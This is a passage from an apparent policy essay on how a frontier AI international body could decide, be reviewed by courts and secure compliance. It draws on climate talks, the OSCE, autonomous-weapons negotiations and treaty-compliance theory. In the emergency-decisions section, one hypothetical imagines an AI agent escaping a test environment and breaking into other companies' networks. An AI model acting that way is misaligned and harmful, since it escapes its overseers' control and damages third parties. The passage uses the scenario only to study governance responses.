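The parties to the UN climate convention never agreed on the voting clause in their draft rules of procedure, so they make substantive decisions by consensus by default. At the Copenhagen conference in 2009, a handful of governments objected to an accord that the major emitters had negotiated, so the conference could only "take note" of it. A year later, in Cancún, more than 190 parties considered a new text that set a goal of keeping warming below 2°C, recorded countries' voluntary pledges and created a fund for poorer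 states.

Bolivia's negotiator, Pablo Solón, objected that the pledges would allow about 4°C of warming. The conference president, Mexico's foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, answered that consensus did not mean unanimity and did not give one delegation a veto. She had his objection noted in the record and declared the text adopted. Solón said that Bolivia would take the matter to an international court, but no court ever ruled on it.

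There was no consensus in Cancún by the ordinary definition, because Bolivia had formally and explicitly objected. The decision held because almost every other delegation wanted it and applauded when it passed. It also helped that Bolivia was a poor country with low emissions, and that the text required little of anyone. It is hard to imagine a chair overruling the United States or China in the same way, especially on a decision they would have to carry out themselves.

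A powerful country can retaliate if a chair overrides it. At the climate conference in Doha in 2012, the Qatari chair gavelled a decision through while Russia was trying to speak against it. The following June, Russia, Ukraine and Belarus refused to approve the agenda of one of the climate convention's two standing committees until governments discussed how they took decisions. The committee lost its entire two-week session. The chair of a frontier AI body might be able to override an isolated member once, over something that the member did not have to implement, but it would be unwise to design the body to rely on this.

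### The OSCE: a body that cannot choose its own chair

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which became the OSCE in 1995, made an exception to its consensus rule in January 1992. The exception allowed members to act without the consent of the state concerned in cases of clear, gross and uncorrected violations of their shared commitments. They limited such action to political steps outside that state's territory. In July 1992 they used the exception to suspend Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro, over the war in Bosnia.

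The suspension excluded Yugoslavia's diplomats from CSCE meetings but gave the CSCE no power inside the country. Yugoslavia responded by refusing to renew the mandate of the CSCE's observers in Kosovo, Sandžak and Vojvodina, who left in the summer of 1993. Yugoslavia returned to the organisation only in 2000, after a change of government. Consensus minus one had allowed the CSCE to reach a decision, but that decision led to the loss of its observers in the places it most needed to watch. Suspending a country with frontier developers could similarly end the visits and incident reports that made its membership useful.

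The exception also fails if even one ally of the offender objects. OSCE members never used it to suspend Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Belarus, which had let Russian troops attack from its territory, could have objected.

Since then the deadlock has extended to the OSCE's own budget. After 2021 the 57 members could not agree on an annual budget, and the organisation ran on monthly interim budgets frozen at the 2021 level while inflation reduced their value, according to Vindobona's *Agreement Reached Just Before the Summit* (2026). Members finally adopted a budget for 2026 in March and one for 2027 in November. Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyansky, said his country joined the consensus on the 2027 budget because the drafters had taken its comments into account, according to TASS's *OSCE Permanent Council adopts 2027 budget* (2026). He added that spending on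 the OSCE's humanitarian institutions, whose work Moscow dislikes, would stay at the 2026 level.

The chair, which passes to a different country each year, has been harder to settle. Armenia, Austria, Azerbaijan, Cyprus, Georgia and Norway applied for the coming years. Russia rejects NATO members on principle, Turkey blocks Cyprus, and the EU blocks Georgia, according to ABC Color's *La OSCE abre su consejo ministerial con dudas* (2026). Consensus is hardest to reach when, as here, almost every candidate is opposed by a different member. Switzerland, the chair for 2026, proposed approving Azerbaijan, Norway, Austria and Armenia together for successive years so that each camp would get something, but Russia would not fully support the package.

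On 4 December the OSCE's ministers left Lugano without deciding who would chair the organisation next. ERR's *OSCE aastakohtumine tõi esile organisatsioonis valitseva kriisi* (2026) reports that no annual meeting had ended this way before. The Swiss official Alexandre Fasel warned in 24hod.sk's *OBSE sa pre Ukrajinu ocitla v bezprecedentnej kríze* (2026) that if members did not agree by the end of the month, the permanent council and committees would not meet or take decisions. Talks were to continue in Vienna.

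When the OSCE had no agreed budget, its staff still got last year's money, so the organisation shrank but carried on. Nothing happens at all without a chair, which gives members that can live without the OSCE leverage over those that cannot. A founding treaty for a frontier AI body could easily avoid this by rotating the chair by alphabet or region unless members agree otherwise, and by renewing the previous budget with an adjustment for inflation. Governments would probably accept such rules at the outset, when nobody knows who will want to obstruct whom.

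### Autonomous weapons: agreeing on a weaker verb

The UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus and have been discussing weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention for more than a decade. Their 2021 review conference sent the subject back to an expert group. According to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, the Swiss delegation complained that some countries were misusing the consensus rule to block change.

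From 2024 to 2026 the expert group had a mandate to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group met formally for 30 days, and its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept one running text that delegations amended. In September 2026 the group adopted its report, which included a description of the weapons concerned and a requirement for human judgement and control over them. According to the unofficial transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria's delegate welcomed the result but said that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia said in the same discussion that it saw no convincing case for any new restrictions.

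*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by Stop Killer Robots, counted a large majority for a treaty by the middle of the week of the November review conference. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how that majority ended up with a weaker text. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgement of the outcome is partisan, but his account of the drafting is detailed. The majority first wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. During the last night it settled for an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning it settled for negotiating an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions, but Russia still refused. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the draft no longer included the prohibitions and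 restrictions.

The parties thus have two more years to draft, by consensus, an instrument that may or may not be binding. Before the conference ended, the Red Cross and campaign groups asked for one year of negotiations and the United States for five, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Accounts of the American role differ. Løvold puts the United States alongside Russia, whereas diplomats quoted in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays the Guardian's reporting, said the Americans had sought agreement while Russia deliberately obstructed it.

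A majority vote could not have bound Russia, because a protocol to this convention binds only the states that accept it. The external cost, in Buchanan and Tullock's sense, was therefore small. But a protocol would have set a standard by which other governments could judge Russian weapons, and Russia evidently wanted to prevent that. Developers' home governments may resist even voluntary AI standards for the same reason.

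Negotiators told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the result was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still function. The same forum has also made law by consensus. Its parties banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely. They also adopted a protocol on unexploded munitions in 2003, so Antena 3 is wrong that the forum has made no new law in 30 years. But few armies had invested much in blinding lasers, while the major powers are already spending heavily on autonomous weapons, and frontier AI is much closer to the second case.

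The majority can also leave the consensus talks and write its own treaty. Governments that wanted to ban landmines did this in 1997, and those that wanted to ban cluster munitions did it in 2008. Most countries joined the landmine ban, and it made the weapons harder to defend in public, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. A treaty on frontier AI without the United States and China would leave out most of the developers.

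### Which frontier AI decisions can wait

Much of a frontier AI body's work can tolerate some delay. Common test methods, a format for incident reports and shared definitions become more useful as more countries use them, and national institutes can work with a draft while diplomats argue over the final version. But the three years the weapons experts took would be too long for a testing standard, because the models it was written for would be out of use. The IMO's method fits testing standards better. Members could agree on the general duties by consensus and let a technical committee update the tests by majority, with a right to opt out.

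Consensus is poorly suited to emergencies involving a dangerous system. If an agent has escaped from a test environment and is breaking into other companies' networks, a response is useful only within hours or days. Even a 72-hour silence procedure is slow for that, and one objection would end it. The most likely objector is the government that hosts the developer, which may dispute the evidence or want to keep the incident quiet. It could also veto penalties, which would weaken any threat of them. Only that government or the developer can shut the system down in time, so members can most usefully agree beforehand on who warns whom, and on what evidence.

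Members of the World Health Organization agreed in advance that its Director-General may declare an international health emergency after hearing an expert committee, without a vote of governments. In July 2022, nine of the fifteen committee members advised against declaring one over mpox, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared it anyway. The recommendations that follow a declaration are not binding, which is probably why governments allow one official so much discretion. A frontier AI body could give its director a similar power to issue an alert and call an emergency meeting.

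Experts could also decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, provided that governments have already defined the threshold and the consequences of crossing it. Tests can largely establish whether a model can break into a well-defended network unaided, but whether the danger justifies withholding the model from hospitals and researchers is a political question that experts have no special standing to answer. The weapons group consisted of "governmental experts", who spoke for their states and needed consensus, so delegating to them only moved the veto to a smaller group. Experts who serve in a personal capacity and decide by majority would avoid that problem, although governments would then fight harder over who appoints them.

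Members can go further and make action the default. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one member can demand an inspection on another's territory at short notice, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The accused state and its friends can't block the inspection by withholding agreement. However, no government has asked for one in nearly three decades. Openly accusing another state is a serious step, and a government that suspects a cover-up at a foreign AI laboratory would hesitate for the same reason.

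## What is missing when no court can review the body

A government that hosts a frontier developer can block most decisions of a consensus body, so it rarely needs a court's protection. Others affected by a decision, such as a company whose model fails a threshold test or a hospital that loses access to the model, have no veto and might want to argue that the body exceeded its powers or got the facts wrong. The host government might want to do the same if the treaty lets a director or expert panel act without a vote.

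Lawyers use "judicial review" for four different ways of bringing such a complaint before a judge. Leaving a court out of the founding treaty removes only some of them.

### Four kinds of review

The EU's Court of Justice can annul an act of an EU institution if the institution had no power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, broke the law or misused its powers. Member governments and EU institutions have two months to challenge an act, as do companies and individuals if it affects them closely enough. A court can annul acts only if the treaty gives it jurisdiction, so nobody can annul the acts of a body whose founders gave no court that power.

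The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court in The Hague, rules on disputes between states. Many treaties let one party take another to the ICJ over what the treaty means. Only states can be parties to these cases, so a member of an international organisation cannot sue the organisation itself, and the organisation's decisions usually come before the court only indirectly.

Civil aviation is an exception. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, governments can appeal to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) when the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) decides a dispute between them. Four Arab states did so after the council agreed to hear Qatar's complaint that they had closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft, and the ICJ rejected their appeal in 2020.

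If a founding treaty has no clause sending disputes to the International Court of Justice, one member can still take another there if both have accepted the court's general jurisdiction in advance. Posner and Yoo's *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (2005) counted 64 such states among the UN's 191 members. Britain was, and still is, the only permanent member of the Security Council among them, so a dispute with the United States or China over frontier AI would almost certainly not reach the court.

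Someone who has suffered a loss can also try to sue the organisation in a national court. These suits usually fail because international organisations have immunity, which protects them from being sued there. The outcome depends on the immunity clause, the agreement with the host country and national law, so leaving out a court clause makes little difference to these suits.

The last possibility is to challenge what a national government does to carry out the body's decision. If Canada suspended a model on the body's recommendation, the developer could ask a Canadian court to overturn the suspension. This kind of review is the least affected when no court can review the body itself, because it rests on each country's own law. It is also the most relevant to frontier AI, since an international body's decisions would normally reach developers through their governments.

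This protection is uneven, however. China's law on suits against the state excludes acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, and courts in many democracies are reluctant to question national security orders. The body's founding treaty could set a minimum level of protection. The Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, requires its parties to make legal remedies available to victims of AI-related human rights violations and to have an independent oversight mechanism (Rotenberg 2025, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

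National courts are also better at stopping a government from following an international body's decisions than at making it comply. In 2006 an American environmental group argued that the US government had allowed more use of the pesticide methyl bromide than the parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer had agreed to. A federal appeals court held that the parties' later decisions were political commitments, which it could not enforce as law. An American court would probably treat a frontier AI council's decisions the same way unless Congress had given them legal force.

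### What an advisory opinion can do

An advisory opinion is the ICJ's answer to a legal question from an international organisation. The UN General Assembly and Security Council can ask any legal question. UN agencies can ask about matters within their own work if the General Assembly has authorised them. Individual governments and companies cannot ask for one.

The UN General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice (ICJ) for an advisory opinion, and no founding treaty can take this power away. No state has a veto in the Assembly, so a majority could ask whether a frontier AI body may inspect a laboratory, even if the body's members had agreed to have no court. A body outside the UN system would normally have to persuade the Assembly to ask on its behalf. UN agencies can ask only about legal questions that fall within their work. In 1996 the ICJ refused to answer the World Health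 Organization's question about the legality of using nuclear weapons because legality fell outside the organisation's work. It answered a similar question from the General Assembly on the same day.

An advisory opinion can correct a clear breach of the rules if members are willing to follow it. In 1959 the assembly of the shipping organisation that later became the IMO elected a safety committee. The treaty reserved at least eight of its fourteen seats for the largest ship-owning nations. The assembly passed over Liberia and Panama, which had two of the eight largest registered fleets, because foreigners owned most of those ships. The ICJ advised in 1960 that the election had broken the treaty. The assembly then dissolved the committee and elected a new one with both countries on it.

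An advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice does not force anyone to act. In 1962 the court advised that the costs of peacekeeping in the Congo and the Middle East were UN expenses, which members had to share. France and the Soviet Union still refused to pay.

Governments can agree beforehand to treat an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice as decisive, as they have done for disputes between the UN and its members over the UN's immunity. The founders of a frontier AI body could do this for a narrow question, such as whether the council has exceeded its powers. They would also need to let a fixed minority of members, perhaps a third, request the opinion, because under a consensus rule a member that expected to lose could block the request.

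### Suing the organisation itself

International organisations have immunity so that the countries they work in cannot put pressure on them through national courts. Immunity also leaves some people with nowhere to bring a claim, and judges have disagreed about how much that should matter.

Two programmers supplied by an outside firm worked at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt. When the agency ended the arrangement, they claimed in the German labour courts that they had become its employees. The courts recognised the agency's immunity and dismissed the case, so the men complained that Germany had denied them access to a court. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999). It gave weight to whether the men had reasonable alternative means of protecting their rights. The agency had an independent appeals board, and the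 men could also have sued the firms that hired them out.

The casebook chapter *Beer and Regan v Germany* (2016) describes that judgment and a companion judgment as the first by an international human rights court on the conflict between immunity and access to a court. The judgments gave organisations in Europe a good reason to set up decent complaints procedures, because they could lose their immunity without them. In 2009, Belgium's highest court denied immunity to the Western European Union, a defence organisation, because its staff appeals commission was not independent enough.

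The UN kept its immunity in the Srebrenica litigation even though the victims' relatives had no alternative procedure to turn to. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 men and boys after overrunning an area that Dutch soldiers were guarding for the UN. Relatives sued the UN in the Netherlands, where the courts upheld its immunity, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected their complaint in June 2013. It held that the lack of an alternative did not automatically defeat immunity, and that national courts should not be able to interfere with military operations authorised by the Security Council.

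The relatives had more success against the Dutch state. In September 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court held it liable for the deaths of three men whom its soldiers had sent out of their compound. If a frontier AI body borrowed inspectors from its members, victims of a bad inspection might similarly be able to sue the country that sent the inspector, while the body that gave the instructions stayed immune.

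American law has moved towards allowing more suits against international organisations. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector lender, lent money for a coal-fired power plant in India. Farmers and fishermen living nearby sued the lender in Washington, saying that the plant had polluted their air and water. A 1945 statute gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments, which was then almost complete. American law has since allowed suits against foreign governments over commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States, as Justia's *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019) explains.

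In the US Supreme Court's *Jam et al. v. International Finance Corp* (2019), seven of the eight justices taking part held that international organisations have only the immunity that foreign governments have today. Perkins and Pei (2019) note in *Jam v. International Finance Corp* that this reversed decades of precedent. The villagers who had sued still lost, because the lower courts later found that their claim concerned conduct in India, not the United States.

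*Jam* matters less for an organisation with a stronger immunity clause in its own treaty, such as the UN. But if the founders of a frontier AI body relied on the 1945 statute, and the body tested models in California for a fee and then leaked one, it could well be sued there. The founders could avoid this by asking for full immunity. In exchange, they should at least provide an independent claims procedure, which would also make European courts more willing to respect the immunity.

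### Kadi and the Security Council

In October 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of suspected al-Qaeda supporters. UN members had to freeze his assets. Kadi could not sue the committee, and no court could annul its decision. But the EU had implemented the listing through its own regulation, so he challenged that.

In 2005 a lower EU court held that it could check the regulation freezing Kadi's assets only against the most basic rules of international law, because the EU had no discretion in carrying out the Security Council's decision. The Court of Justice disagreed in September 2008. It applied the EU's ordinary standards and annulled the regulation as far as it concerned Kadi. Nobody had told him what the evidence against him was, so he could not defend himself and the judges could not check whether the freeze was justified. The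 judges insisted that they were reviewing only the European regulation and not the UN decision behind it.

The ruling left the UN listing in place, but EU countries would have been unable to carry it out, even though the Security Council's decisions bind them. The judges gave the EU three months to fix the problem, and the European Commission listed Kadi again after giving him a short summary of reasons. A lower EU court annulled that listing too, in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld its judgment in 2013. By then the UN had removed him from its list through an Ombudsperson's office, which the Security Council had created partly in response to such cases.

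A regional court changed how the Security Council behaved, but only after years of litigation and only because Europe's participation mattered to the sanctions. Kadi lost in the United States, where a federal court upheld the American freeze on his assets in 2012 under a more deferential standard. Courts reviewing national measures in different countries can reach different conclusions about the same person and much the same accusation.

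If a frontier AI body advised its members to suspend a model, a European court might restore access for lack of evidence while an American court upheld the suspension. A developer would naturally start with the most sympathetic court. The body could reduce the risk by sending national authorities enough of its evidence to defend their decisions, since a recommendation without evidence would be the easiest to challenge.

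### The case for having no court

The usual argument for leaving out a court is that states hosting frontier developers will not join a body that is subject to one, and that a body without those states cannot oversee frontier AI.

Powerful states do join international bodies with binding dispute settlement. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the IAEA, the body that leaders most often propose as a model. Article XVII of its statute sends disputes about the statute to the ICJ if negotiation fails and the parties have not agreed on another method. All three also belong to ICAO, whose council's decisions on disputes can be appealed to the ICJ. Russia filed such an appeal in September 2025, after the council held it responsible for shooting down flight MH17 over Ukraine. The three countries have also joined the WTO, whose members cannot opt out of its dispute system.

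These examples are weaker than they look. The ICJ has never decided a case under the IAEA clause, so no government has yet been bound by a ruling under it. The United States later blocked the appointment of the WTO's appeal judges. The treaties closest to military power mostly don't require states to go to court. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no court clause, and under the Chemical Weapons Convention disputes go to the ICJ only if both sides agree. Frontier AI is both a commercial product and a potential weapon, so governments could reasonably use either group of treaties as a model.

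Recent American behaviour is stronger evidence for the premise than the older treaties are against it. In 1984, three days before Nicaragua sued it over attacks on its ports, the United States announced that it would not accept the ICJ's jurisdiction over Central American disputes. The court held it to an earlier promise to give six months' notice. The United States then withdrew from the court's general jurisdiction and ignored the judgment.

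The United States had joined an optional protocol on consular relations, which let it sue Iran over the hostages at the American embassy in Tehran. It left the protocol in 2005, after losing cases about foreigners on death row. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for AI bodies, notes a wider shift in American policy from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

States can get round the problem with reservations, which are statements made on joining a treaty that a particular clause will not apply to them. The United States and China both joined the Genocide Convention with reservations to its clause on ICJ jurisdiction. When Yugoslavia sued over NATO's bombing in 1999, the ICJ removed the case against the United States from its list because of that reservation. The Soviet Union had withdrawn its reservation in 1989, so Ukraine could sue Russia in 2022. The ICJ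 ordered Russia to suspend its invasion, but Russia did not comply.

A frontier AI treaty could include a court clause and still attract the countries that host most of the laboratories, provided it allowed reservations. But those countries could then opt out of the clause, leaving it to bind countries such as Brazil and Kenya in disputes with each other. A reservation normally works in both directions, so if the United States opted out, Kenya could not sue it and it could not sue Kenya. That is fair, but the court still could not hear the most important disputes, which would involve the host countries.

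The premise about oversight is mostly true of training and testing, which importing countries cannot control, but less true of sales. A group of large importers could regulate the models sold in their markets, as the EU does, and accept a shared court.

Even if both premises held, the conclusion would be too broad, because they count only against compulsory rulings that bind the host states. They are compatible with advisory opinions, an independent tribunal for staff and injured outsiders, or review in members' own courts. Host governments might even want a limited court to check decisions that a director or an expert panel could take without their consent.

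A court would also do little about a consensus body's failure to act, which is probably its main weakness, because judges can annul a bad decision far more easily than they can get 100 governments to agree.

### Speed, secrecy and expertise

Another practical objection is that courts are too slow to keep up with frontier AI, lack the expertise to judge cases about it, and are too open to handle secret evidence.

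International cases tend to be slow. The General Assembly asked for an advisory opinion on climate change in March 2023 and received it in July 2025. But courts can act faster when they need to. In 1999 the ICJ ordered the United States to halt the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, one day after Germany applied. Arizona executed him anyway, so the court's speed was not the problem in that case.

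Judicial review also need not delay an emergency measure. In the EU, a challenged act normally stays in force during review unless the court suspends it. A frontier AI body could issue an alert at once and defend it in court later. The developer would bear the losses in the meantime, so a right to compensation for unlawful alerts would matter more to the developer than a quick hearing.

Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. Evidence that a model can break into computer networks might include a working attack, which should not be revealed in open court. National courts have ways to handle such evidence. In Britain, a judge can examine secret material in a closed hearing where a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, represents the excluded party's interests. After seeing the material, the advocate generally cannot discuss it with that party, so the party may be unable to explain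 evidence that only looks damning. The European Court of Human Rights requires governments to give detained suspects enough information to answer the case against them.

Closed hearings work in domestic courts because a government trusts its own judges with secrets. The United States would be unlikely to give details of a new cyberattack to a panel that included a Chinese judge, and China would be unlikely to give them to a panel that included an American one. In the ICJ's first case, in 1949, Britain cited naval secrecy in refusing to produce its orders to warships that had struck mines off Albania, and the judges drew no conclusion against Britain from the refusal.

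However, many complaints would not depend on secret information. A court can decide in public whether the council had a quorum, whether the treaty allowed the inspection, or whether the panel heard the developer before ruling against it.

Judges do not need to be AI researchers to review the body's decisions, because they can use deferential review. They check that the body acted within its powers, followed its procedure and had evidence that could reasonably support the decision, but they do not decide the technical question again. The ICJ took a similar approach to Japanese whaling in 2014. After hearing scientists from both sides, it asked whether the number of whales Japan planned to kill was reasonable for its stated research aims, without deciding whether the research was good. Deferential judges can end up accepting whatever experts tell them, but in that case the court ruled against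 Japan.

The best existing model may be the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the UN's law of the sea tribunal in Hamburg. It hears cases against the International Seabed Authority, an intergovernmental body that controls mining in international waters and adopts its mining rules by consensus. The chamber can decide whether the Authority exceeded or misused its powers in a particular case, but it can't replace the Authority's judgement with its own or strike down its rules. Mining companies can bring some complaints themselves.

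Members cannot opt out of the chamber's jurisdiction, and China and Russia are members. The United States is not a member, but its objections to the treaty went well beyond the chamber. The arrangement is largely untested, since by 2025 the chamber had decided only one matter, an advisory opinion in 2011. Still, two powerful states have accepted limited judicial review of a body that works partly by consensus.

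### Whether independent tribunals work better

Leaving out a court would matter little if international courts rarely changed what governments do. Eric Posner and John Yoo, two American law professors, came close to this view in a 2005 article. They argued that the most successful tribunals are dependent ones, in which the disputing states choose the judges for a single case. In their account, these judges want to be chosen again, so they look for a result both sides can accept. Permanent judges with fixed terms are freer to follow their own ideals or favour states outside the dispute, and governments then ignore their rulings.

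To test this, Posner and Yoo gave each tribunal one point for each of five features of independence: states could not refuse its jurisdiction once a dispute arose, no state had a right to a judge of its own nationality, the tribunal was permanent, its judges had fixed terms, and outside states could intervene. Ad hoc arbitration scored zero and the WTO's appeal body scored five. They then compared the scores with how often states used each tribunal and obeyed it. Their clearest figures are for the ICJ, from 1947 to 2003, because it hears cases on three bases.

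| How the ICJ got the case | Judgments | Judgments with compliance data | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states agreed to submit the dispute | 15 | 14 | 12 (86%) |
| Clause in a treaty | 47 | 15 | 9 (60%) |
| General acceptance in advance | 30 | 10 | 4 (40%) |

As the theory predicts, states comply less often when they have less control over the case. But the data cover only 39 of the 92 judgments. If two more of the ten states in the bottom row had complied, their compliance rate would have matched the rate for treaty clauses. States may also agree to submit mainly their easier disputes, as the two authors acknowledge.

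Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter replied the same year in *Why States Create International Tribunals* (2005), citing a study by Colter Paulson of all fourteen contested ICJ cases filed since 1987 that had reached final judgment. Paulson found full compliance in nine and partial compliance in five. He also found no link between compliance and an agreement to submit the case, since three of the five states that had signed one complied only in part.

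They also disagreed about trade. Posner and Yoo compared the WTO with its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), under which a losing state could block a ruling. Losing states complied fully in 54% of 68 GATT cases from 1980 to 1994, and in 73% of 41 WTO cases from 1995 to 2000. Posner and Yoo dismissed the difference as statistically insignificant. The test gave a p-value of 0.14, so a difference at least this large would appear about one time in seven if the two systems were equally effective. This is weak evidence that the WTO was more effective, and it gives no support to the older system. Helfer and Slaughter objected that the choice of years made GATT look better than its full record, in which losing states complied fully in 42% of cases.

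Helfer and Slaughter also listed fifteen courts that Posner and Yoo had left out, all of them independent on the five-point scale. If such courts served governments badly, it would be odd for governments to keep creating them and bringing cases to them. More than 80% of the cases international courts had heard by 2002 dated from the previous thirteen years. But much of that growth came from the two main European courts, which Posner and Yoo had set aside because they considered Europe unusually integrated. Helfer and Slaughter conceded that few states had accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the ICJ or the law of the sea tribunal.

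Their more important objection is that compliance does not measure effectiveness. A tribunal can have a perfect record and change nothing if the promises it enforces are easy to keep, and it may change a great deal by enforcing demanding ones even if states ignore half its rulings. They argued that governments accept independent judges to make their own promises believable, then limit those judges through appointments, budgets and the wording of the treaty. They expected this arrangement to matter most for ambitious agreements and for shared problems, where each state is tempted to let the others bear the burden. Frontier AI fits that description because each host government would like foreign laboratories to be restrained while its own remain free.

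Overall, the exchange gives much more support to Posner and Yoo's weaker claim, that nobody had shown independent tribunals to be more effective, than to their stronger claim, that independence does harm. It is only partly relevant to a frontier AI body, because most of the data concern whether a state obeyed a ruling against it. Among the main examples, only the EU's court regularly annuls acts of the organisation it belongs to, and it is one of the courts that Posner and Yoo set aside.

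The dependent tribunal that Iran and the United States set up in 1981 resolved nearly all of about 3,900 claims, and its awards were almost always paid. But it had special help, as Helfer and Slaughter point out, because part of Iran's frozen assets was already in a foreign bank, with instructions to pay the winners. A frontier AI treaty could do the same for compensation claims by requiring host governments or developers to deposit money before an accident happens.

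## Getting members to comply without a court

The Iran-US tribunal could pay successful claimants because the money was already in a bank. A frontier AI body would mostly need things that governments cannot deposit in advance, such as prompt incident reports or a regulator that makes developers test their models. If no court can order a government to deliver these, the body depends on the government's own reasons for keeping its promises and on what other members can do to it if it breaks them. Scholars have long disagreed about which matters more.

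### Two explanations of compliance

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) start by assuming that governments generally mean to keep their treaties. They admit that nobody can prove this, because there is no sensible way to count compliance. For example, Iraq respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and it is unclear how to weigh the one against the other.

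It is plausible that governments will usually comply with a treaty even without a court, because officials have no time to keep reconsidering whether each treaty is worth following. They follow the rule unless somebody makes a strong case for breaking it. Governments also negotiate their treaties and can refuse terms that do not suit them. And officials, like most people, feel some obligation to obey the law.

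Chayes and Chayes argue that governments that fail to comply with a treaty have seldom decided to cheat. The treaty may be unclear about what it forbids, the government may lack the means to do what it promised, or the change may take years. Sanctions do little about these problems, and they are expensive and hard to organise. A treaty body would do better to clarify its rules, make members' conduct visible and help members that are struggling to comply.

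Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that governments usually comply with treaties, but argue that they can do so by signing only treaties that require little of them. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at concerts and finds no difference between her district and one that made no cuts, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces.

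Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and consider equal cuts. Each would gain in the short run by cheating while the other complied, and this temptation grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts get deeper. A threat to abandon the treaty for two periods is enough to sustain a cut of 5%, but even a threat to abandon it for ever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's inputs, but in general deeper treaties need heavier penalties.

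Downs and colleagues have mixed evidence that more demanding agreements need stronger enforcement. Trade fits well, since governments strengthened enforcement when they moved from the GATT to the more demanding WTO. The nuclear arms treaties of the 1970s also fit, because they demanded little and had almost no enforcement. But the United States and the Soviet Union later agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, again with no penalty for cheating. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody can say how far that treaty changed Soviet behaviour. They may be right, but the same difficulty arises whenever researchers try to measure how far a treaty changes what states would have done anyway.

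Some governments do cheat on treaties deliberately. Under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, Japan built a cruiser 20% heavier than it announced, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit. Unclear wording or a shortage of engineers cannot explain the excess weight.

Both theories are likely to apply to a frontier AI body, but to different duties. A government that files its incident reports late probably has too few staff, while one that lets its leading company skip a test to release a model before a foreign rival has probably chosen not to comply.

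### How likely a penalty has to be

A government that is considering a breach can compare what it would gain, G, with the loss it should expect. That loss depends on the chance d that others detect the breach, the chance a that the body then acts, and the loss S that it imposes when it does. The threat deters the breach if

G < d × a × S.

Suppose a member would gain 10 from a breach, others would detect it 80% of the time, and the penalty is 40. If the body acted on every detected breach, the expected penalty would be 0.8 × 40 = 32. To deter the breach, the body therefore has to act on more than 10/32, or about 31%, of detected breaches. The table gives this threshold for other values, with the gain still at 10.

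| Chance of detection | Penalty of 25 | Penalty of 40 | Penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 31% | 13% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 20% | impossible | impossible | 50% |

If the accused government can veto the decision, a is zero and the size of the penalty makes no difference. Consensus minus one removes that veto, but the government's allies can still block the penalty. If each ally does so 70% of the time, independently of the others, a single ally reduces a to 30%, which is already too low in the example.

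Other governments can also react on their own, for instance by restricting trade. If they impose a loss E whenever a breach comes to light, the condition becomes G < d × (a × S + E). In a body where the accused has a veto, E alone has to deter the breach, and in the example it would have to exceed 12.5. A smaller loss still helps a body that can act. With E at 5, the body needs to act only 19% of the time.

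A government that breaches usually gains partly by avoiding the cost of complying, and aid can cover some of that cost. If aid reduces the gain from 10 to 6, the required chance of action falls to 19%, as it does with an outside loss of 5. The two theories therefore address different parts of the same inequality. Chayes and Chayes would reduce the gain and improve detection, while Downs and his colleagues would make the penalty larger or more certain.

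The formula also leaves out delay. At an interest rate of 5%, a penalty of 40 that arrives five years after the breach is worth only about 31 to a government deciding today, so the body would have to act about 40% of the time. A more basic limit is that the formula assumes the government is able to comply. If the government cannot afford to, a heavier penalty makes it poorer without changing what it does.

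### The Montreal Protocol and Russia

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits its parties to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. A committee runs its non-compliance procedure in place of a court. Such procedures are meant to help states meet their duties, but they can also lead to harsher measures, such as suspending a state's rights under the treaty, as *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* (2024) explains.

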